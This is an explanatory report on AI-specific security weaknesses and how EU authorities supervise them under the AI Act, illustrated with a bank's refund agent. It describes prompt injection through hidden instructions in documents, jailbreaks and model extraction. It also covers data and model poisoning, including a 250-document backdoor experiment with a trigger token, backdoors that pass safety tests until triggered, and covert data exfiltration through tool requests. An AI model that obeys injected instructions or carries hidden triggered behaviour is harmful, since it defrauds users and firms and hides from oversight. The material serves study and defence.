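# AI-specific attack surfaces and the cybersecurity duties of the authorities that supervise AI systems

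## How AI systems are built and who supervises their security

An artificial intelligence (AI) system works from patterns learned from data, whereas conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. This gives attackers new ways to attack, such as tampering with the data a system learns from, feeding it inputs that cause mistakes, or copying what it has learned. The public bodies that supervise AI have to deal with these attacks. In Europe, they largely use powers that legislators first devised for physical goods, banks and personal data. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act. Its original text is in *EU AI Act* (2024) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, and the July 2026 amendments are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) from EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

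Banking is a good example because AI is already common there. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it.

### From training data to a working agent

A bank might want an automated agent to answer customers' questions and settle small complaints. It buys access to a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, and builds the agent around that model instead of training its own.

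The model is built from training data, an enormous body of text taken largely from the public web. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving ability. The developer then trains the model further on examples of helpful answers and on ratings of the model's attempts. The developer controls this process by choosing and filtering the data and deciding when to stop, but did not write most of the data. Anyone who publishes a web page may have contributed to it, and the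 bank sees almost none of it.

The next step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the bank's own material, such as a few thousand past customer conversations, so that the model learns the bank's products and tone. The bank chooses the examples, but whether it controls anything else depends on what it bought. Some developers let customers download the weights, so the bank can fine-tune and run the model on its own machines. Others keep the weights on their servers, so the bank uploads its examples and gets access to the fine-tuned model without receiving a copy.

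At deployment the bank makes the agent available to customers, who control what they type. The bank writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, decides who must log in, and keeps the records. If the developer hosts the model, each customer's message goes to the developer's servers and the answer comes back from there, so the developer controls those servers and can usually replace one version of the model with another.

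The model's weights contain nothing about this month's overdraft fees, and retraining it for every price change would be slow and expensive, so the bank keeps its documents in a searchable store. When a customer complains about a €35 overdraft fee, retrieval software finds the passages that best match the complaint and passes them to the model with the complaint and the bank's standing instructions. The model receives all of this as one continuous text. The bank controls the store but may not have written everything in it, because such stores accumulate suppliers' PDFs, forwarded emails and files that customers upload.

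A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when the bank connects it to tools, which are programs that look up an account or pay a refund. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool, the account number and the amount, and ordinary software carries it out. The bank controls which tools the agent has, what limits apply, and which requests wait for an employee's approval. Another company, such as a payment processor, may run the tool itself. A misled model with access to tools can send the customer money as well as give a wrong answer.

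Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. The bank is the provider of the agent, because it built the agent and puts it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, because it uses the agent in its work. If it had bought a finished agent under the seller's name, it would normally be only the deployer. The Act assigns duties according to these roles, which only loosely match who controls the system. With a hosted model, the bank is responsible for the agent even though it cannot inspect the model, which is the agent's most important part.

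### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists usually describe what they are protecting as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to some information can read it. The bank loses it when one customer gets the agent to reveal another customer's balance. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended. It fails when someone adds a false refund policy to the document store. Availability means that the service works when people need it. It fails when a flood of long requests that need a lot of computation overloads the service. One attack can cause more than one of these failures. If the bank has to switch the agent off while it looks for the false policy, it loses availability as well as integrity.

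Four more words are easy to mix up:

- A threat is someone or something that could cause harm, such as a fraudster who wants refunds.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that the fraudster could use, for example a model that accepts a false story about a cancelled order.
- A control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a cap on refunds.
- Risk, as the AI Act defines it, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

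A common way to estimate risk is to multiply the number of successful attacks by the loss from each. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month, 2% succeed, and each success costs the bank €200. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × €200, or €4,000 a month. If the bank caps refunds at €50, the expected loss falls to €1,000, although the model is just as easy to deceive. A control can therefore lower the risk without removing the vulnerability, and a supervisor who asks only whether the bank has fixed the vulnerability will miss that. However, the expected loss is an average, so it is a poor guide to the damage from a rare attack that empties many accounts at once.

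Recital 76 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in the act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists training data sets and trained models among the targets attackers can exploit, along with the ordinary computers and networks that AI systems run on. A thief who steals an employee's password to reach the document store is therefore also attacking the bank's agent.

### Which authority supervises the agent

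The AI Act's requirements depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The act bans some practices, places its most extensive requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency about the use of AI in some other cases, and places few requirements on the rest. Its cybersecurity requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, under Article 15, and to the most capable general-purpose models, under separate provisions.

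Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside assessment under EU product law. It is also high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes credit scoring but not general customer service. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary of the draft by the law firm William Fry, the provider's stated purpose is the main test, and a single high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. An agent that explains fees and pays refunds would therefore not be high-risk, but adding credit scoring would make it so.

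The categories are based on the harm a system may do to people's health, safety and rights when used as intended, so they are a poor guide to how attractive the system is to attack. The refund agent, for example, appeals to fraudsters because it can move money, whatever purpose the bank wrote in the instructions for use.

The AI Act's basic enforcer is the market surveillance authority, a national body. The name comes from product safety, where such authorities check goods such as toys and machines. Each member state chooses its own, and the choices differ considerably. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists one national contact point per country. Italy put forward its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Lithuania its communications regulator and Spain, provisionally, a specialised AI agency. As of April 2026, the entries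 for 19 of the 27 states were blank, about eight months after the legal deadline for naming authorities. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the financial supervisor is by default the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that banks provide or use in direct connection with financial services. A state can pick another authority if it ensures coordination. A recital on the same site adds that financial supervisors can include the new checks in their existing supervision. One advantage of this arrangement is that these supervisors already know the banks and visit them. National authorities should also report to the European Central Bank "without delay" any finding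 that bears on the soundness of the euro-area banks it oversees. In Germany, the financial supervisor, BaFin, now also checks AI systems below the high-risk level. According to the industry site banking.vision, it looks at whether customers can tell that they are talking to a chatbot.

The developer that sold the bank its model has a different supervisor, the AI Office, which is the European Commission department responsible for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026. On the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the Office became the sole supervisor of certain AI systems, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

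The bank's agent falls outside that group because the bank built it on somebody else's model. If the bank had instead subscribed to the developer's own finished assistant, the AI Office would supervise the developer for both the model and the assistant, and the national authority would supervise only the bank, as deployer. If the national authority suspected the developer of a breach, it would send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which under the 2026 regulation has up to four months to state whether it will act, a long time if somebody is exploiting the fault. Financial supervisors still oversee high-risk systems that financial institutions themselves provide, even where the institution also made the model.

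Other authorities have jurisdiction over the agent for reasons that have little to do with AI. The data protection authority can examine it under privacy law because it handles names, balances and complaints. Article 74 also points to data protection authorities as the natural market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts. Cybersecurity authorities protect the networks and organisations that essential services depend on, typically by issuing guidance and handling reports of attacks. Product regulators have no role in supervising the bank's agent, but they would supervise the AI in a surgical robot, since Article 74 leaves AI in regulated products to the authority that already supervises the product.

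No authority in this arrangement oversees the whole chain. Tampering with the developer's training data could cause the bank's customers to lose money, but the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor supervises the bank.

Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations, often private companies, that a state has approved to assess certain products before sale. The provider applies to one and pays it. A notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but it is not an authority and cannot fine anyone or order a system off the market. Even where the 2026 regulation makes the Commission responsible for an assessment, the Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and bills the provider directly. The regulation's list of specialities for these bodies includes "Agentic AI", but the bank would probably never deal with one, because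 the list covers AI in regulated products and biometric systems, and providers of credit-scoring systems do their own assessments.

### What a supervisor can do

Most of the powers come from the EU's general law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which the AI Act extends to AI systems. A supervisor's main instruments are these:

- Rules and guidance tell firms in advance what the authority expects, as the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems do.
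- Document requests oblige a firm to hand over technical documents and details of its suppliers, and for high-risk AI they extend to the data sets behind the system.
- Inspections let officials enter business premises unannounced and gather evidence there.
- Testing can include buying a product under a cover identity and taking it apart to see how it works.
- Incident reports oblige providers of high-risk systems to tell the authority when a system has led to certain serious harms.
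- Corrective orders require a firm to fix a fault, warn users, or withdraw or recall the product.
- Fines punish a breach, and for general-purpose models they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office has additional powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can order a firm to give access to a system and explain it, seal premises during an inspection, and impose a daily penalty on a firm of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies.

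Several of these instruments are hard to apply to AI. An inspector can buy a toaster and keep it in a laboratory, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers and may change the following week. Under Article 74, an authority gets the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have failed or been exhausted. The source code of the bank's agent is mostly the program around the model, while the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which the article does not mention by name. Orders can also be slow, because the authority must normally give the firm at least 10 working days to respond before issuing one. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the firm afterwards.

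The 2026 regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, an authority that finds a bank's credit-scoring system easy to manipulate cannot rely on the Act's security requirement and must use banking or data protection law instead.

The bank and the developer must secure their systems, and the supervisor uses all these instruments to check that they do. The supervisor must also protect the information it collects and the systems it runs. After a thorough investigation, its files may hold the bank's training data, the layout of the bank's tools and a list of weaknesses that the bank has not yet fixed. Article 74 puts that material under the act's confidentiality rules, but the supervisor is still a useful target for anyone who wants to attack the bank.

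## What makes a vulnerability specific to AI

An AI-specific vulnerability is a weakness that arises from how a model learns or interprets input, and that conventional software would not have. For example, a fraudster could take money through the bank's refund agent by typing a message that causes the model to ignore its refund rules. This works only because a trained model determines how the text it receives is treated. The fraudster could also take the money by stealing an employee's password, but that method would work against almost any computer system.

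Article 15(5) of the AI Act refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining the term. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) suggests testing whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by imagining that a program following human-written rules replaces the model. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. This test classifies the persuasion problem, but not the password problem, as AI-specific.

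### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI and failures without an attacker

If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks a bank employee into revealing a password, that is an attack with AI. The same email would work against a bank that uses no AI. A message that manipulates an AI refund agent is an attack on AI, even if the fraudster wrote it by hand. In the preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, the US standards agency NIST treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas.

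Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI overlap because an attacker can use one model against another. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a method in which one model writes manipulative messages, a second receives them and a third judges whether they worked. The attacker doesn't have to refine the messages by hand and needs no access to the target beyond being able to query it.

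The agent can also pay a wrong refund when nobody is attacking it, for example if the bank changes the layout of its fee table and the model reads the wrong column. The AI Act puts such errors under robustness, in Article 15(4), and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). NIST's taxonomy also excludes failures that involve no attacker. However, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts accidental causes as cyber threats too, so "cybersecurity" has two meanings in EU law.

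Supervisors, too, do not always separate cybersecurity from robustness. In its guide to Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), calls feedback loops a fundamental concept of AI cybersecurity. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This can happen without an attacker, and the Act deals with it under robustness.

The same weakness can also lead to an accident or be used in an attack. If mud on a stop sign makes a car's vision model misread it, the failure is accidental, but a vandal who works out which marks have that effect can cause it on purpose. The engineer has the same fault to fix in both cases, and the first report of a misread sign may not show whether it was an accident or an attack.

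### Three ways to draw the boundary

Article 15(5) lists five classes of AI-specific vulnerability. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, and model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that others build on. Adversarial examples, which the Act groups with "model evasion", are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. Confidentiality attacks extract the model, its hidden instructions or its training data. The fifth class, "model flaws", is harder to interpret because a flaw is a property of the model rather than an attack, and Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in machine-learning research. They read it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, which is nearly circular. They also regard the list as open-ended, so the article may cover attacks it doesn't mention.

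NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity. It separates predictive AI, such as a credit-scoring model, from generative AI, such as a chatbot, and then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the access the attacker needs. The goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's limits on a system's outputs. Because the taxonomy sorts by goal, one technique can appear several times, and prompt injection appears under all four.

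CEN-CENELEC circulated the draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. The draft keeps the Act's five classes, adds a heading for threats to generative models, and explicitly excludes conventional cybersecurity. Its definitions differ from the Act's and from NIST's.

| Attack or weakness | AI Act, Article 15(5) | NIST taxonomy | Draft standard prEN 18282 |
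|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Covers the training data set | Covers training data; tampering with a document store comes under indirect prompt injection | Covers training data and data that the system retrieves while running |
| Model poisoning | Covers pre-trained components used in training | Also covers malicious updates when several parties train a model together | Repeats the Act's wording in its scope |
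| Inputs that cause mistakes | Any input designed to cause a mistake | "Evasion", a class for predictive AI | An adversarial example is a small change to an ordinary input; model evasion is broader |
| Prompt injection | Does not name it | Direct if the main user attacks, indirect if a third party does | Direct if the instructions are in the user's input, indirect if they are in other data |
| Confidentiality attacks | Names them without a definition | "Privacy compromise", including leaks from connected resources such as email | Attacks that work through outputs, responses or interfaces |
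| Getting round safety limits | Does not name it | A separate goal, misuse | Can fall under direct prompt injection |
| Running up computing costs | Does not name it | An attack on availability | Has no heading of its own |
| Model flaws | Names them without a definition | Has no such class | Has its own heading |

Prompt injection is the hardest case to classify. It occurs when a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to give one. Suppose a customer's PDF contains a hidden instruction to pay €500 and a bank's agent follows it. The PDF could count as an input designed to cause "a mistake" under the Act. But the model was trained to follow instructions, and it therefore made a mistake only by the bank's standards. The draft standard's definition of an adversarial example does not settle the question, because it requires a small change, and a paragraph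 of new instructions is hardly small. The draft avoids this problem by defining prompt injection separately.

NIST and the draft standard both distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection, but the attack in this PDF would be direct under NIST's scheme, because the customer is the system's main user, and indirect under the draft, because the instructions arrive inside a document. If one authority counted incidents using NIST's scheme and another used the draft's, their figures for direct and indirect attacks would not be comparable.

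A false refund policy in the bank's document store is equally hard to classify. The draft standard would count it as data poisoning, but the Act's wording covers only tampering with training data. NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection, although a false policy doesn't have to contain an instruction.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AI has no widely accepted counterpart to CVE, a US catalogue of known software flaws, or to CWE, a companion list of types of software weakness. Companies therefore decide for themselves which vulnerabilities count as AI-specific. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) collected 140 "AI-specific vulnerabilities" from the policies in which AI vendors invite outsiders to report flaws. About 41% concerned models, 23% the systems around them, and the rest features such as content generation.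 The system group included conventional flaws in a new setting, such as weaknesses in the file formats that store models.

### Tests of specificity

The replacement test of Nolte and colleagues works well in clear cases, but it can mislead when the model itself is the target. If written rules replace the model, there are no weights to steal, but the network vulnerability that would have let a thief in remains. The test therefore has to apply to the vulnerability rather than to the theft of the weights.

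A more direct test is whether the flaw lies in learned behaviour or in code. A programmer can usually point to the lines that cause a coding flaw, but the cause of a learned flaw is spread across the model's weights. Real systems often combine the two. When the refund agent's software passes every payment request from the model to the payment tool unchecked, that coding decision lets a learned weakness cost the bank money. The bank can correct the code even if it cannot correct the model.

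If nobody can patch a flaw, that is useful evidence that it is specific to AI, but not proof. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts ordinary software flaws, which developers often fix with small code changes, with adversarial examples against image classifiers, where more than a decade of research has brought little progress. However, some conventional flaws also last for decades, such as the insecurity of BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic.

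If ordinary security scanners cannot find a vulnerability, that is another sign that it may be specific to AI. These scanners mostly look for known patterns in code and files. According to Vassilev and colleagues, scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but finding the vulnerabilities that model poisoning introduces requires new methods. This test depends on current tools, however, and an AI-specific flaw is still AI-specific after someone builds a scanner that can find it.

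The answer to the question about learned behaviour therefore determines whether a vulnerability is AI-specific. The answers on patching and scanning are more useful for deciding what to ask of a firm. If a patch exists, a supervisor can ask when the firm will install it, and otherwise has to ask how the firm limits the damage.

Prompt injection passes the test even though it closely resembles SQL injection, a conventional attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database carries them out. Vassilev and colleagues trace both problems to a similar cause, which is that data and instructions travel through the same channel. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the typed text to the database separately from the command, but a language model receives everything as one text, and its learned behaviour determines which parts it follows.

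### Hard cases

If a thief breaks into a developer's network through an outdated server and copies a model's weights, the vulnerability is conventional, because the flaw is in ordinary software, a patch probably exists and a scanner should have found the server. AESIA also treats unauthorised access in general as conventional, although its guide lists stealing a model among "extraction attacks". The draft standard describes confidentiality attacks as working through a system's outputs and interfaces, which fits reconstructing a model by sending it many queries better than copying a file.

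An ordinary flaw in a server can have consequences specific to AI. A thief who uses it to steal a model's weights can study the model privately and design stronger attacks, which researchers call white-box attacks. A supervisor who looked only for AI-specific vulnerabilities would miss the server flaw that made those attacks possible.

Malicious code in a downloaded model file is also a conventional problem. Some file formats can carry a program that runs when somebody opens the file, whatever else the file contains. A scanner can often detect the program, and a safer format removes the risk. But the same file can also contain poisoned weights, which make the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. A clean scan for malicious code is very little evidence that the weights are safe. The term "model poisoning" in the Act could cover both kinds of tampering. NIST's taxonomy also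 mentions malicious code under that term, although elsewhere it limits its scope to attacks that exploit the statistical properties of models.

A customer who persuades an AI refund agent to break its rules is exploiting learned behaviour, so the vulnerability is clearly AI-specific. However, an authorised customer may not fit the EU AI Act's description of an attacker. Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties". A customer with a valid login is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

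AESIA reads the phrase broadly. Its guide includes attacks by users, "legitimate or not", such as a legitimate user who extracts other people's earlier queries, and attacks by insiders who act outside their proper functions. Nolte and colleagues likewise place jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. The broad reading makes sense, because the bank authorised the customer to ask about an account and not to rewrite the refund rules. A narrow reading would exclude many of the people best placed to manipulate a chatbot. However, AESIA's guide is not legally binding, and a provider could argue for the literal meaning. Some companies do not regard every such case as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* quotes the travel company Skyscanner describing some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

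Queries sent only to run up computing costs can be either conventional or AI-specific attacks. A flood of ordinary questions is a conventional attack, and the bank can limit how many each customer may send. Other queries exploit how the model processes input. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to query a model, and short hidden instructions that set a model to work on a long, pointless task. If an ordinary question costs the bank 1 cent and a crafted one costs 50 cents, 10,000 crafted questions cost €5,000 instead of €100. The weakness is AI-specific if the extra cost comes from the model's learned response, even though an ordinary control, such as a cap on computing time, can contain it. Article 15(5) does not list this attack, but its general duty covers attempts to alter a system's "performance", and Nolte and colleagues include denial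 of service among the threats it addresses.

### How much of the AI Act concerns AI-specific risks

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover much more than attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of them address risks specific to AI. It first splits Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations, using the Act's numbering and words such as "shall" and "may". It then removes the four from Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles after it, and seven that give permission instead of imposing a duty. It also removes six addressed to bodies such as the Commission and seven that only introduce other requirements, which leaves 87.

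Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the 87 into those that directly address an AI-specific risk, those that require a process and those that require documentation. Each vote counted as 0.33, 0.66 or 1 for low, medium or high confidence. For example, one high-confidence and one medium-confidence vote for "AI risk" would total 1.66 and beat two low-confidence votes for "process", which would total 0.66.

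Of the 87 requirements, 27 (31%) were about AI risks, 40 (46%) about processes and 20 (23%) about documentation. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, were about processes, while six of the eight requirements in Article 15 were about AI risks.

The raters also labelled the risks they saw behind the requirements, and two researchers merged the 107 labels into 40 distinct risk sources. Only five of these come from the list of attacks in Article 15(5). Most of the others, such as unrepresentative data or people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, need no attacker. Some would fail the replacement test. Unauthorised access to sensitive information, for instance, threatens any database.

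The percentages make the counts look more exact than they are. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for the AI-risk category, which matters most here. All four raters worked at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that raters with legal expertise might have judged differently. The study covers the Act as originally published, excluding its rules for general-purpose models.

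Prompt injection is not among the 40 risks because the researchers kept only those they could trace to the legal text. They describe the list as a minimum and warn against using it as a compliance checklist, since Article 9 obliges providers to look for other foreseeable risks. A supervisor would have to add prompt injection to the list for the bank's refund agent.

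## Poisoning of training data and models

Training software adjusts a model's weights slightly after each example, so a person who can change some of the examples can change the model. For example, a fraudster could insert false records into the past complaints that a bank uses to fine-tune its refund agent. In every false record, the customer quotes the same invented order code and the bank pays at once. Each record adjusts the weights so that the agent is more likely to pay when the code appears. Genuine complaints never contain the code, so they do little to undo the association.

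The fraudster has created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, in this case the order code. The bank could test the agent on thousands of ordinary complaints and find nothing wrong, because the agent has learned to handle those properly.

Researchers have built backdoors triggered by a style of writing or a type of sentence structure rather than a specific code or phrase, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that turn harmful when their standing instructions mention a certain year, and that pass standard safety tests until then. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger, but with the trigger also sends data out through an extra tool request. A supervisor could detect this from the log of tool requests,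 but not from the conversations alone.

### Poisoned data, poisoned models and plain bad data

Four different problems could make the bank's agent pay refunds that it should not pay:

- With data poisoning, such as the fraudster's false records, the bank has to remove the bad examples and train the agent again.
- In model poisoning, someone tampers with the pre-trained model before the bank builds on it. The bank could check every one of its own records and still not find the cause.
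- In the poisoning of retrieved documents or of an agent's memory, the attacker leaves the weights alone and plants false material where the agent will read it, such as the document store or the notes that some agents keep between conversations. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, consider hostile instructions in documents and web pages especially dangerous because models take them in silently. However, the bank can usually end the attack by deleting the material.
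- With plain bad data, there is no attacker. An employee may have labelled a batch of rejected refunds as approved.

One event can fall under two of these headings. If someone poisons web pages that a developer uses for training, this is data poisoning for the developer, while a bank that later buys the model receives a poisoned model.

More bad data usually does more harm to a model, but the relationship is not simple. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share of the training data and measured the rise in perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The rise was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard theory predicts that a is 2, which means that doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the rise in perplexity. The measured values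 of a were not whole numbers, however, and changed with model size and training length. A share of bad data that is acceptable for one model may therefore be too much for another.

For high-risk systems, the cause of wrong outputs also affects which legal duty applies. Schnitzer and colleagues link wrong labels, errors and gaps in data to Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, and poisoning to Article 15(5). A supervisor who has seen only the wrong outputs may not know which of the two articles a firm has breached.

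Even data that no one has tampered with can produce something like a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers could exploit these much like planted triggers. The report covers a multi-year research programme on backdoors at IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies.

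### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

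The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

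Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then a long stretch of gibberish. The aim was to make a model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes more random, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly degraded.

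The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size. The backdoor also took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the models had processed in between.

The number of poisoned examples was also decisive in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the team continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. A backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests, so its general performance did not reveal the backdoor. In the other, the team fine-tuned existing assistants. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the German trigger to work more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

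The results do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a finished commercial chatbot. Models with 13 billion weights are small by current standards, and writing gibberish or German is a simple behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safety limits. The researchers also did not show that a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they put the Pythia models through a simplified version of that training, the German backdoor almost disappeared.

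### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller than for the smallest.

An earlier experiment had given the attacker 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so a supervisor could reasonably regard a bigger training set as safer. But if 250 documents are enough for both, the extra data gives no protection. It may even increase the danger, because collecting more of the web gives attackers more places to plant documents.

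Because the attack needs a fixed number of documents, a high percentage of vetted data should not reassure a supervisor. If a developer reports that 99.99% of a 260-billion-token training set comes from vetted sources, the remaining 0.01% is still 26 million tokens. That is enough for about 15,500 documents of this length, some 60 times as many as the attack needed. Spot checks don't help much either. If the set contains 260 million documents and an inspector reads 10,000 of them at random, the chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents is about 1%. A supervisor would learn more by asking how many documents an outsider could get into the data, and through which sources.

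In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a comment planted on a public web page is to end up in training data. They simulated the process instead of posting on real sites, using pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove poor material. Multiplied together, these figures give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of success on any one page. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

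However, the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 of them might have much less effect. Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of such text by training small models on material that favoured one company over a competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poison amounting to 0.001% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Most of this effect disappeared after further training turned the model into an assistant, when the figure was 53.6%, against 51.3% for a clean model.

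### Finding a backdoor

TrojAI mainly developed two ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the investigator has similar models to compare it with. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that could activate the backdoor. It was more successful in the programme's tests but needs much more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods unworkable for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

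Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on three signs:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the text, and its output becomes much less varied.
- The model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples, so the scanner can get it to repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger.
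- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose trigger produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who only rent access to a model can't use it. It works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code.

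An attacker may also be able to suppress the third sign. When Souly and colleagues tried near-copies of their trigger on the poisoned Pythia models, some worked at first, but nearly all failed after the models were trained further on clean data.

Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to detect. In one TrojAI test, the four best detectors separated poisoned from clean language models perfectly, but on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely and the worst did little better than guessing. Such a backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a refund trigger works on one attempt in five, a fraudster who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one payment.

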